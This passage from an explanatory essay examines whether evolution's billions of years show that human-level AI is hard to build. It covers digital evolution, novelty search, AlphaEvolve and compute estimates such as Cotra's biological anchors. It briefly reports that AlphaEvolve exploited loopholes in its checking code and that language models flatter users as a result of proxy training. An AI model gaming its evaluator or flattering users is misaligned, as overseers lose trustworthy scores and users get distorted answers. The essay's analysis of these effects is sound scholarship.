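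The duration argument does not depend on calling natural selection an "optimiser". The breeder's equation involves no goal, and a comparison between selection and an engineer can use the correlation between intelligence and fitness instead of a goal. Biologists can estimate that correlation in living animals, but they have to infer it for extinct human ancestors from skulls, tools and models.

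## From 2003: evolution run on computers

Researchers can run evolution on a computer, choose what it selects for, and restart it from the same ancestor as often as they like. They can therefore test whether a search does better when they aim it directly at the result they want.

In 1958 Richard Friedberg, then at IBM, made an early attempt to have a machine find its own programs. Each program had 64 instructions, and one task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0). Whenever a program worked, the machine made its instructions more likely to appear in later programs. The machine solved a few very simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than drawing whole programs at random would have.

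Friedberg's programs could only pass or fail, unlike the phrases in Dawkins's program, which got credit for partial success. An instruction that is vital in one program may be useless in another, so a program's success was poor evidence about any single instruction. The machine also changed one instruction at a time, so it kept testing near-copies of programs that had just failed. In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) improved the method and found that scoring the instructions could help, compared with similar machines without scoring. The improved machine was still slightly worse than chance. They had more success when they divided a problem into parts and took them in order of difficulty.

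### Digital organisms

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), tested how much such intermediate steps matter. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. A program that copies itself faster leaves more descendants. The experiment worked like this:

- Each population started as 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. An average copy of the ancestor contained 0.225 mutations.
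- A program could earn extra processing time by reading in strings of 32 bits and putting out the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 kinds of instruction, called nand, did any logic, so a program had to build every other function out of it.
- Nine functions earned a reward, and the reward doubled with each further nand operation that a function needed. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU gives a 1 wherever two strings match, and it needs at least five nand operations.

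The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions ran 2^25 times as fast, or about 34 million times.

After nearly 16,000 generations, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski's team then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes, against 12.2 million in the first group. They tested more because their genomes stayed shorter and copied faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of 50 instructions.

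No particular step was essential for evolving EQU. The team withdrew the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations for each. Of these 360 populations, 124 still evolved EQU.

In one population the researchers traced every mutation on the way to EQU. It took 111 steps, of which 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and only two individuals carried the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed that harmful mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform it. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way. Harmful mutations can therefore sometimes move a population off a local optimum.

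Lenski and his colleagues expected readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that were useful for building EQU. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex organs evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good defence of Darwin, but the experimenters set rewards that rose with difficulty, and nobody knows how closely the rewards in nature followed that pattern for intelligence.

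The experiment also doesn't show that a target does harm, because EQU earned the same reward in both groups. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned nothing. These populations needed a reward for the final result as well as for the steps towards it.

### Novelty search

A reward can also rise steadily and lead the search the wrong way. Lehman and Stanley studied this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and a kind of compass that pointed towards the goal. A small neural network steered the robot. An evolutionary algorithm varied the network, starting with simple networks and gradually adding connections.

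In the ordinary version, robots that finished closer to the goal had higher fitness. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, and to reach the goal a robot first had to move away from it. Selection therefore kept the robots that went furthest into a dead end. Researchers call this kind of fitness score deceptive.

In the other version, which Lehman and Stanley called novelty search, the goal played no part in selection. The program compared the place where a robot finished with the places where others had finished, using both the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The score was the average distance to the k nearest of these places:

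novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, 1st nearest) + … + dist(x, kth nearest)]

A robot scored low if it stopped in a crowded dead end and high if it stopped in an empty corridor, whether or not the corridor led anywhere. Once robots had filled the places that were easy to reach, only those that could get round corners finished somewhere new.

| Test | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
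|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the easier maze, rewarding closeness took three times as many trials as novelty search. In the harder maze, it did no better than choosing parents at random. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Novelty search produced robots that walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when robots were scored on distance. Many of the robots scored on distance never learned to step repeatedly, apparently because early attempts at stepping end in a fall.

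In the last row of the table, the two walls are gone, so a robot could wander off in endless directions outside the maze, and each counted as novel. Novelty search had worked because the walls left few new things to do except explore the corridors. The experimenters had also helped it by measuring novelty by where a robot finished. When they measured novelty by distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is simply better.

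A better measure of progress, the remaining distance along the corridors, would have led the robots straight to the goal, but calculating it takes a map of the maze, which would already show the route. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley propose more generally that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Graphics chips are one example from the history of AI. Engineers developed them for video games, and anyone funding hardware in the 1990s only for its closeness to human intelligence would probably have passed them over.

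### Whether the missing target was a handicap

These experiments weaken a common reply to the duration argument, that evolution was slow because it never aimed at intelligence. If life had been selected only for intelligence from the beginning, there would have been hardly any differences in intelligence to select among the earliest cells, just as the populations rewarded only for EQU had no differences in EQU to select. Later, such selection might have discarded animals with better jaws or hearts in favour of slightly cleverer ones that could not have fed a large brain. Natural selection rewarded better jaws and hearts for other reasons, so it may have reached intelligence sooner than a search that selected only for intelligence.

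Evolution still has other weaknesses, because variation is blind and each improvement takes many generations to spread. An engineer can also reward intermediate steps, look for novelty, or change the score when progress stops. Lenski and his colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program for EQU themselves, while 50 populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved one. The researchers succeeded because they understood what the instructions did, and without that understanding, a target would have been little use to them.

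A few researchers think engineers should copy evolution's lack of an objective. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, blames several faults of language models, such as flattering their users, on training them towards a measurable stand-in for what people want. He proposes a simulated ecology in which small units compete for energy and nobody scores their answers. He thinks this structure would make it impossible for the units to exploit a gap between the score and the intention. He relies partly on novelty search, which he says consistently outperformed search with an objective, although it did not do so in the maze without outer walls.

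Zare offers a theory but no experiment, and experience with Avida gives reason to doubt it. Charles Ofria once tested each mutant in a separate environment and tried to remove any that copied itself faster than its ancestor. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and resumed afterwards, even though they had no score to exploit. If units survive by getting energy, selection will improve whatever gets them energy, which may not be what the designer wanted.

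### What a score alone can teach

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities selection can produce in a reasonable time even when it does have a target. In the model that Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, set out, an organism faces n conditions, each of which is either present or absent. For every combination x there is a best response f(x), which is +1 or −1. For example, the response might be whether a cell should make a certain protein. The organism's own response is r(x), and the combination x occurs with probability D(x). Its performance is

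Perf = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x), summed over all combinations.

This is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, 0 if it is right half the time and −1 if it is always wrong. Evolution then proceeds in steps:

1. The current organism produces a limited number of variants.
2. Each variant meets a sample of situations, and its average result estimates its performance.
3. If any variants are better than the current organism by at least a small margin t, one of them replaces it. Otherwise a variant that is about equally good does.

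A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets within any chosen error ε of perfect performance from any starting point, and the numbers of variants, samples and generations it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and the number of conditions, n. With 100 conditions, n² is 10,000, but 2^n is about 10^30, which is too many possibilities for any population to search.

Valiant proved that some functions are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. One class consists of rules such as "respond if conditions 1 and 4 are both present". A mutation adds a condition, removes one or replaces one with another, and enough of these changes bring a measurable improvement. The proof offers limited reassurance about real organisms because the sample size it uses grows as (n/ε)^6. For 100 conditions and an error of 1 per cent, that is around 10^24 situations for each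 variant. Real populations might manage with far fewer, but the proof does not show that.

Parity functions are the main example of what this process cannot learn. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of certain switches are on, and nobody knows which switches count. If the true set is switches 1 and 3, the guess "1 and 2" is right in exactly half of all cases. So is the guess "1, 2 and 3", although it is only one switch away from the truth. Every wrong set scores 0, the same as random guessing, so selection cannot favor guesses that are closer to the truth. With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 possible sets.

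Someone who can look at individual cases can solve the puzzle easily. Each observation of the switches and the lamp gives one equation, and a little over 100 random observations are usually enough to solve for the set. Selection cannot use these individual observations because it depends only on an organism's total success. Turing had made a similar point about teaching by reward and punishment alone.

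Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning, in which the learner finds out only how well each proposed rule correlates with the right answers. He also showed that even the simple "and" rules are no longer evolvable if the process must work for every possible distribution of conditions. Evolution is therefore at a disadvantage both because its variation is blind and because it gets very little information from each trial.

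Parity is also hard for engineers' usual methods. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the standard training of neural networks fails on large parities, for a closely related reason. The difficulty of evolving parity does not rule out the evolution of complicated organs. Valiant suggests that evolution works in stages, each with its own target. The results of one stage become inputs for the next, so complexity can grow without limit as long as every layer is useful by itself. EQU, a parity function of two inputs, fits this account because it evolved only where simpler functions brought a reward.

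The limit applies to what selection can encode in genes, and much less to what an animal can learn during its life, because the animal experiences individual cases. Once brains that learn had evolved, not every useful behaviour had to arise through differences in numbers of offspring. Valiant concludes that building a machine with human-level performance should be seen as a learning task, and that the machine has to learn, among other things, knowledge that our ancestors acquired through evolution.

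### Whether evolution learns

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that learning theory is relevant to evolution. They note that the theory explains how a system can use past experience to direct its future behaviour, which long seemed irrelevant to an "uninformed" process such as evolution. According to the University of Southampton's summary, *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), this could better explain how natural selection produces designs that look intelligent.

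The idea depends on how genes build bodies. Suppose separate genes controlled the growth of an animal's left and right legs. A mutation that lengthened one leg would make the animal limp, and two matching mutations would rarely occur together. But if another mutation put both legs under the control of one gene, a single later mutation could lengthen both. Mutations would still arise without regard to need, but their effects on the body would no longer be a random sample of possible changes, because past selection would have removed many of the useless ones. A population with this arrangement can cross a valley in one step instead of two.

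In simulations that Watson and colleagues published in 2014, selection repeatedly favoured a few different body patterns. As it did so, the network of interactions between genes changed by the same mathematical rule as a simple neural network that stores memories. Afterwards, the gene network readily produced those patterns from random starting points.

Past selection helps later evolution only when new problems resemble old ones, and selection cannot favour a link between genes for its usefulness a million years later. Simulated networks are also weak evidence of how often past selection helped in nature. But if it often did, evolution became a better search over time, and the first billion years are a poor guide to the pace of the last billion. The duration argument would also be slightly stronger, since engineers would have to match a search that had improved.

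### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, gives a large language model the job that Turing gave his experimenter, which was to think of promising changes instead of waiting for random mutations. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the model as a "mutation operator" with knowledge of the subject. The system works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, and an evaluator that scores any candidate automatically.
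2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model.
3. The model suggests changes to the code.
4. The system runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. High-scoring programs that work correctly join the collection, and the loop repeats.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how the system avoids filling its collection with near-copies of one good program. It can keep separate populations, called islands, or the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. This partly addresses the problem of deceptive scores. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, the search changes only the programs, not the language model.

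AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. The next month, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers.

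Saving one multiplication matters more for larger matrices, because the method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so the saving compounds. For matrices with 4,096 rows (4^6), the number of multiplications is reduced to (48/49)^6 of what it was, a fall of about 12 per cent. The practical gain is smaller, since computers also spend time on additions and on moving data. The result is more interesting as a discovery, because mathematicians had spent 56 years looking for improvements on Strassen's method.

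AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched for the 48 products by gradient methods, instead of guessing them directly. It reached a good enough program after 15 successive changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains why this is efficient. Running the language model takes a lot of computation, so the model designs search strategies that a computer can then run many times with little computation.

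Google DeepMind also tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered. Results got worse when the language model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when a smaller model proposed the changes. Selection and well-informed variation therefore both contributed. The language model had learned from text and code that people wrote, so AlphaEvolve shows how much prior knowledge can shorten a search, but it is not an example of finding intelligence without such knowledge.

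The evaluator is the other main restriction. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve worked on 67 mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, reported that the system was very good at finding loopholes in the checking code, such as rounding tolerances that were too generous. A loophole in a geometry problem is usually easy to spot and close. Evolving general intelligence this way would require an evaluator for general intelligence, and a high score on any fixed set of tests might come from a similar loophole.

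Most of the later systems keep the loop and change what goes into it. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a lack of good ideas can limit progress outside mathematics. Its system, DeepEvolve, searches the scientific literature before each change and did clearly better than evolving the code alone. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) applies a similar approach to geography, where a language model with no specialist material is poor at judging how places relate to one another. The paper compares versions of its system that range from no added knowledge to full retrieval from a scientific library. Both systems go further in Turing's direction by making the proposed changes better informed.

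Others apply the method to new problems or make it more widely available. The Zarankiewicz problem asks how many ones a table of zeros and ones can contain before some set of rows and columns, of a given size, has a one at every crossing. A 3 × 3 table, for example, can contain six ones without any two rows and two columns having ones at all four crossings, but not seven. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* used a loop like AlphaEvolve's to construct better tables. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source system that performed competitively on one set of tests with a single freely available language model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists systems from the same year, including KernelFoundry, which evolves low-level programs for graphics chips, and EvoX, which evolves the search method as well as the solutions.

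### The same picture from different networks

Even when a search reaches its target, the result may differ internally from what an open-ended search would have produced. Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. A small neural network draws each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Visitors seldom had a final picture in mind, but their choices led to a recognisable skull, a butterfly and an apple.

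In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley set such pictures as targets for the same kind of evolutionary algorithm. It scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target, and usually failed to reproduce the pictures. Kumar and his colleagues used gradient training to teach networks to draw the same pictures, and the results were almost identical to the originals. An engineer who has a finished example can therefore reproduce it with gradient training, even when an evolutionary search for the same target fails.

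The two kinds of network were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth or make one eye wink without disturbing the rest of the skull. The network had separate parts for separate features and used one mechanism for both halves of the face. In the trained network, changing a connection usually distorted the whole picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and his colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. They suspect that large AI models have it too, and that it makes them worse at learning new things and at being creative.

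The skulls differ strikingly, but the cause is uncertain. The evolved networks grew gradually from simple ones, and people who know what a face looks like selected them. Either of these might matter more than the absence of a target. The experiment covers only three pictures and very small networks, and Kumar and his colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. If they are right, two systems with the same score today could differ greatly in how easily anyone can improve them.

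## From 2010: the argument that engineers can match evolution

Proponents of the duration argument cite the length of evolution as evidence that engineers will fail, but others draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that if a process without foresight produced human intelligence, people who can plan should be able to produce it too, and probably faster. Moravec made roughly this argument in 1976. From 2010, philosophers set it out premise by premise, which makes it easier to see how much of it rests on evolution and how much needs other support.

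### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the shortest version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his conclusion is about reproducing human performance, and he leaves aside whether the machine would be conscious. "Before long" means within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. The things that might prevent it are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate efforts to stop it.

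The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers argues that evolution needed no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster. He notes that someone could object that evolution had help from a superior intelligence or a non-mechanical process, or that it needed enormous luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. To make such doubts explicit, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who suspects divine help or extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, and the second becomes more plausible.

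The added words don't address the worry about a complex history, because a process can be entirely mechanical and still be too long or too intricate for anyone to repeat. Colliding continents raised the Himalayas without a miracle, but no engineer expects to build a mountain range. The second premise therefore needs some reason to think that intelligence is easier to build than a mountain range, and the fact that evolution produced it isn't one.

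Chalmers looked for that reason in the methods available to engineers. They might copy a brain neuron by neuron, breed programs by variation and selection, or build a system that learns. They might also write the whole program by hand, though he doubted this would work. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also conceded that the pioneers of every method had made optimistic predictions that failed. All of this is evidence about engineering, and people can weigh it just as well without knowing about evolution.

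### Whether the mind is wholly physical

Evolution does more to support the word "mechanically". Masley (2026) argues in *The unlearned lessons of evolution* that if evolution was unguided, it built every part of human thought from physical parts, in small steps, with no information added from outside. He thinks many people who accept evolution still talk as if real understanding or creativity were something more than this.

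Masley argues that if a non-physical mind pushed a neuron, energy or momentum would appear from nowhere, and that physicists are fairly sure they know every particle and force that matters in a brain. Masley also argues that natural selection could use a non-physical ingredient only if the ingredient affected how well organisms reproduced and DNA could encode instructions for using it. Experiments should already have detected an ingredient with effects that large.

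This is a strong argument against a non-physical ingredient that helps people think. It is weaker against the view that consciousness is non-physical and has no effects. But an ingredient with no effects could not make anyone better at a task, so an engineer who only wants to match human performance could ignore it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some non-physical views of consciousness, but he still sees little evidence that the brain needs non-physical processes that nobody could create artificially. People who believe that God guided evolution, or that the intellect belongs to a soul, will reject Masley's starting point.

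Even if Masley is right, two gaps remain. First, a physical process isn't necessarily computable. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes. Human-level AI would still be possible, but needing such devices could delay it for a long time. Second, a wholly physical mind might consist partly of a living body, so a supporter of the embodiment argument can agree with everything Masley writes about physics.

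### Shulman and Bostrom's two versions

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that people tend to run together. In one of them, evolution's success is a sign that the problem is manageable, whatever method engineers use. They call this the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
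3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building a machine as intelligent as a person is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If the task is not extremely hard, engineers will probably finish it before too long.
5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

"Non-hard" means roughly that evolution could be expected to produce human intelligence without extraordinary luck, and whether it could is a separate dispute. Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth.

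They point out that the third premise, about engineers, needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. That support would be evidence that people are getting better at solving problems in general, or that AI researchers in particular are good at finding new tricks. But someone who is confident enough in engineers will expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, and so doesn't need the premise that intelligence was easy for evolution to produce. The argument can therefore change the minds only of people who are moderately confident in engineers.

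The other version is the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the third and fourth with the claim that people will before long be able to run as much selection on a computer, within a human timescale, as natural selection carried out in our past. Engineers could then breed an intelligence without understanding how it works. They would need much less cleverness than in the first version, but the argument depends on a forecast of computing power and an estimate of how much computation would match evolution. Shulman and Bostrom attempted the estimate.

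### The cost of repeating evolution

Computer scientists measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second.

Shulman and Bostrom left most of the history of life out of their count. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells energy, and nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Eric Baum, a computer scientist they cite, thinks some of the relevant progress came earlier, in how genomes are organised, which would mean the count starts too late.

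They also decided not to count organisms. There are 4–6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells alive today and only about 10^19 insects, but the expensive part of an evolutionary algorithm is usually testing each candidate. To find out how intelligent a candidate is, the computer may have to run its brain while the brain develops and learns. So they counted neurons:

- If each of the 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there are 10^24 insect neurons. This is deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
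- Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Before agriculture, humans contributed fewer than 10^18 of these.
- A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating all of them in real time takes 10^25 × 10^3 = 10^28 FLOP/s.
- Squeezing a billion years into one year multiplies the speed by 10^9, to 10^37 FLOP/s, which the computer must keep up for the whole year.

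The answer depends heavily on how much detail a simulated neuron needs:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Computer needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1–10 | 10^34–10^35 FLOP/s |
| Very simple model | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) model | 1.2 million | 10^40 FLOP/s |
| Detailed model that divides each neuron into compartments | 10^9–10^10 | 10^43–10^44 FLOP/s |

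Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34, and the published figure is probably a slip. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation about every 17 minutes, and they mention no model that needs so little computation.

The slip matters for Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even a century of progress would not close the gap. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, supercomputers would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century. That is just enough for the low end of their published range, but a thousand times too slow for the low end of the corrected range, so their conclusion holds after the correction.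 For the very simple neuron model, the wait would be about 140 years.

### What an engineer could leave out

Nobody who wanted to breed an intelligent program would copy nature in full. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies that they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily:

- Natural selection does not select only for intelligence, and a cleverer animal can lose out because it needs more food or matures more slowly.
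- In very dangerous surroundings, animals die too young to benefit much from learning.
- Where selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, and any later improvement that builds on it has to wait.
- Populations get stuck on local optima. An engineer could notice this and make the search explore more widely, or set a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests.
- Much of selection's effect goes into unrelated traits, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
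- Organisms keep producing mutations that have reliably been lethal.
- Evolution makes no use of statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations.

They add that a good test of a candidate might need far fewer operations than simulating its whole brain for its whole life.

These savings would plausibly remove many factors of ten, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that they cannot say whether the number is 5, 10 or 25. Starting from 10^37 FLOP/s, that would leave 10^32, 10^27 or 10^12 FLOP/s. The first is 10^16 times the speed of the K computer, and the last is a ten-thousandth of its speed. With that much uncertainty, the argument from evolutionary algorithms doesn't show whether breeding an intelligence was hopeless in 2012 or already feasible. Shulman and Bostrom accept this, and say that without an estimate of the savings one has to rely on the argument from problem difficulty.

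The larger figures may be too high. Some items on the list overlap, so their savings can't simply be multiplied together. Choosing parents by test score, for example, both strengthens selection for intelligence and ends selection for resistance to parasites. In the earlier example of mice in a maze, choosing parents by score moved the average about fifty times as fast as selection in the wild, which is less than two factors of ten. The populations in Avida that were rewarded only for the final function never evolved it, so some selection that looks wasted may have supplied steps that a more direct search would miss.

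The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, which evolution didn't need because animals lived in the real world. A sceptic could insist that the simulation copy nature closely, and if it had to be accurate down to the particles, the computation would be far beyond any conceivable machine. Robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to operate in real time, and repeating important parts of evolution might take them millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature would be the best place to breed intelligence. That seems right for abstract reasoning, since a program can practise proofs without a simulated physical world, but it is less clear for abilities that depend on handling objects.

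### Cotra's total and the largest known training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used evolution in a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. She worked from six comparisons with biology, or anchors. At one extreme, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, explains, the lifetime anchor counts the computation in one human brain as it matures. At the other, the evolution anchor counts all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons. For that she multiplied a length of time by a rate:

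10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

(10^16 seconds is about 300 million years. Nervous systems are roughly twice as old as that, but a factor of two hardly matters here.)

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a computer that runs at 10^37 FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, which is about 3,000 times Cotra's total. Most of the difference comes from how much computation each estimate assumes per neuron. With 10^25 neurons, Cotra's rate is one FLOP per neuron per second, which is the lowest assumption in the 2012 estimate. The corrected low end of that estimate, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, is three times Cotra's total.

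Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reworked an estimate based on thermodynamics and proposed 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, a bit less than a fifth of Cotra's figure. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, thought her figure might be too low because she counted neurons but not the environment. One reply was that a program might evolve by playing simple games for an enormously long time, in which case simulating the environment would take little computation.

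According to Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Other runs may have been larger. Developers often publish too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch AI has to infer the computation from how well a model performs.

| | Total FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
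| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Cotra, evolution | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, evolution | 1.8 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Cotra, neural networks (medians) | 10^31–10^38 | 2 × 10^4 – 2 × 10^11 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

One of the largest AI data centres has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision that developers use for training, so the site can perform about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It would need about 4.5 trillion years to reach Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP. The largest training runs for language models have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would reach Cotra's figure about twenty years after Grok 4. But nobody could pay for twenty more years of that growth unless chips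 became far cheaper and far more energy-efficient.

The duration argument's premise that engineers can run only a far smaller search than evolution did is therefore correct. The gap is about 14 orders of magnitude on Cotra's estimate and larger on most of the others. These totals are not evidence for or against the argument's separate premise that engineers cannot skip most of evolution's search.

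### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such totals are no use for forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with forecasters from Moravec in 1988 to Cotra's employer in 2020. One is somebody on the internet who, in about 2006, estimated the computation behind the human brain at roughly 10^43 operations and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off.

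Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing them by computation seems more respectable only because people know less about how either one uses it.

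He also claims that the error had a predictable direction. When human-level AI arrives depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know, and how much hardware they need given what they know. Forecasters can graph only the first. But knowledge mostly accumulates, so the method that eventually works will probably need less hardware than any method people can name today. Re-running evolution was an extreme case, since its main attraction was that it required no idea of how to design a mind. Yudkowsky says that he thought the 2006 figure absurdly high at the time, though he did not foresee that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, would replace evolutionary search.

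The analogy is convincing against anyone who treats evolution's total computation as a best guess. It is less effective against Cotra, who used the evolution anchor as an upper bound and gave most weight to anchors based on neural networks. For those, she began with a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its own experience, then asked how much experience it needs before a trainer can tell whether it did well. If one second is enough, training takes relatively little compute. If it takes years, as it does for natural selection to act on a way of life, each lesson takes tens of millions of times as much. This difference is the main reason her medians range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. She also expected better algorithms to keep lowering the requirements, taking the evolution figure down to about 10^36 by 2100. Yudkowsky replies that researchers will look for a different method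 that needs less compute, rather than just run the same one more efficiently.

Cotra's overall forecast was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published there in February 2026, Alexander credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and what larger training runs would achieve, but judges that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. By then, most estimates had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a similar shift in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, and the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the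 previous survey's.

So the forecasts have moved in the direction Yudkowsky predicted. This gives him some support, but more against Cotra's whole method than against the evolution anchor, which had little influence on her dates. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge which methods are reliable.

### An upper bound on one route

A total that comes from one method, such as evolution's four billion years, sets an upper bound on what is needed, not a minimum. A thief who tries one code per second will open a four-digit safe in under three hours, but would need only a few seconds if he found the code written down.

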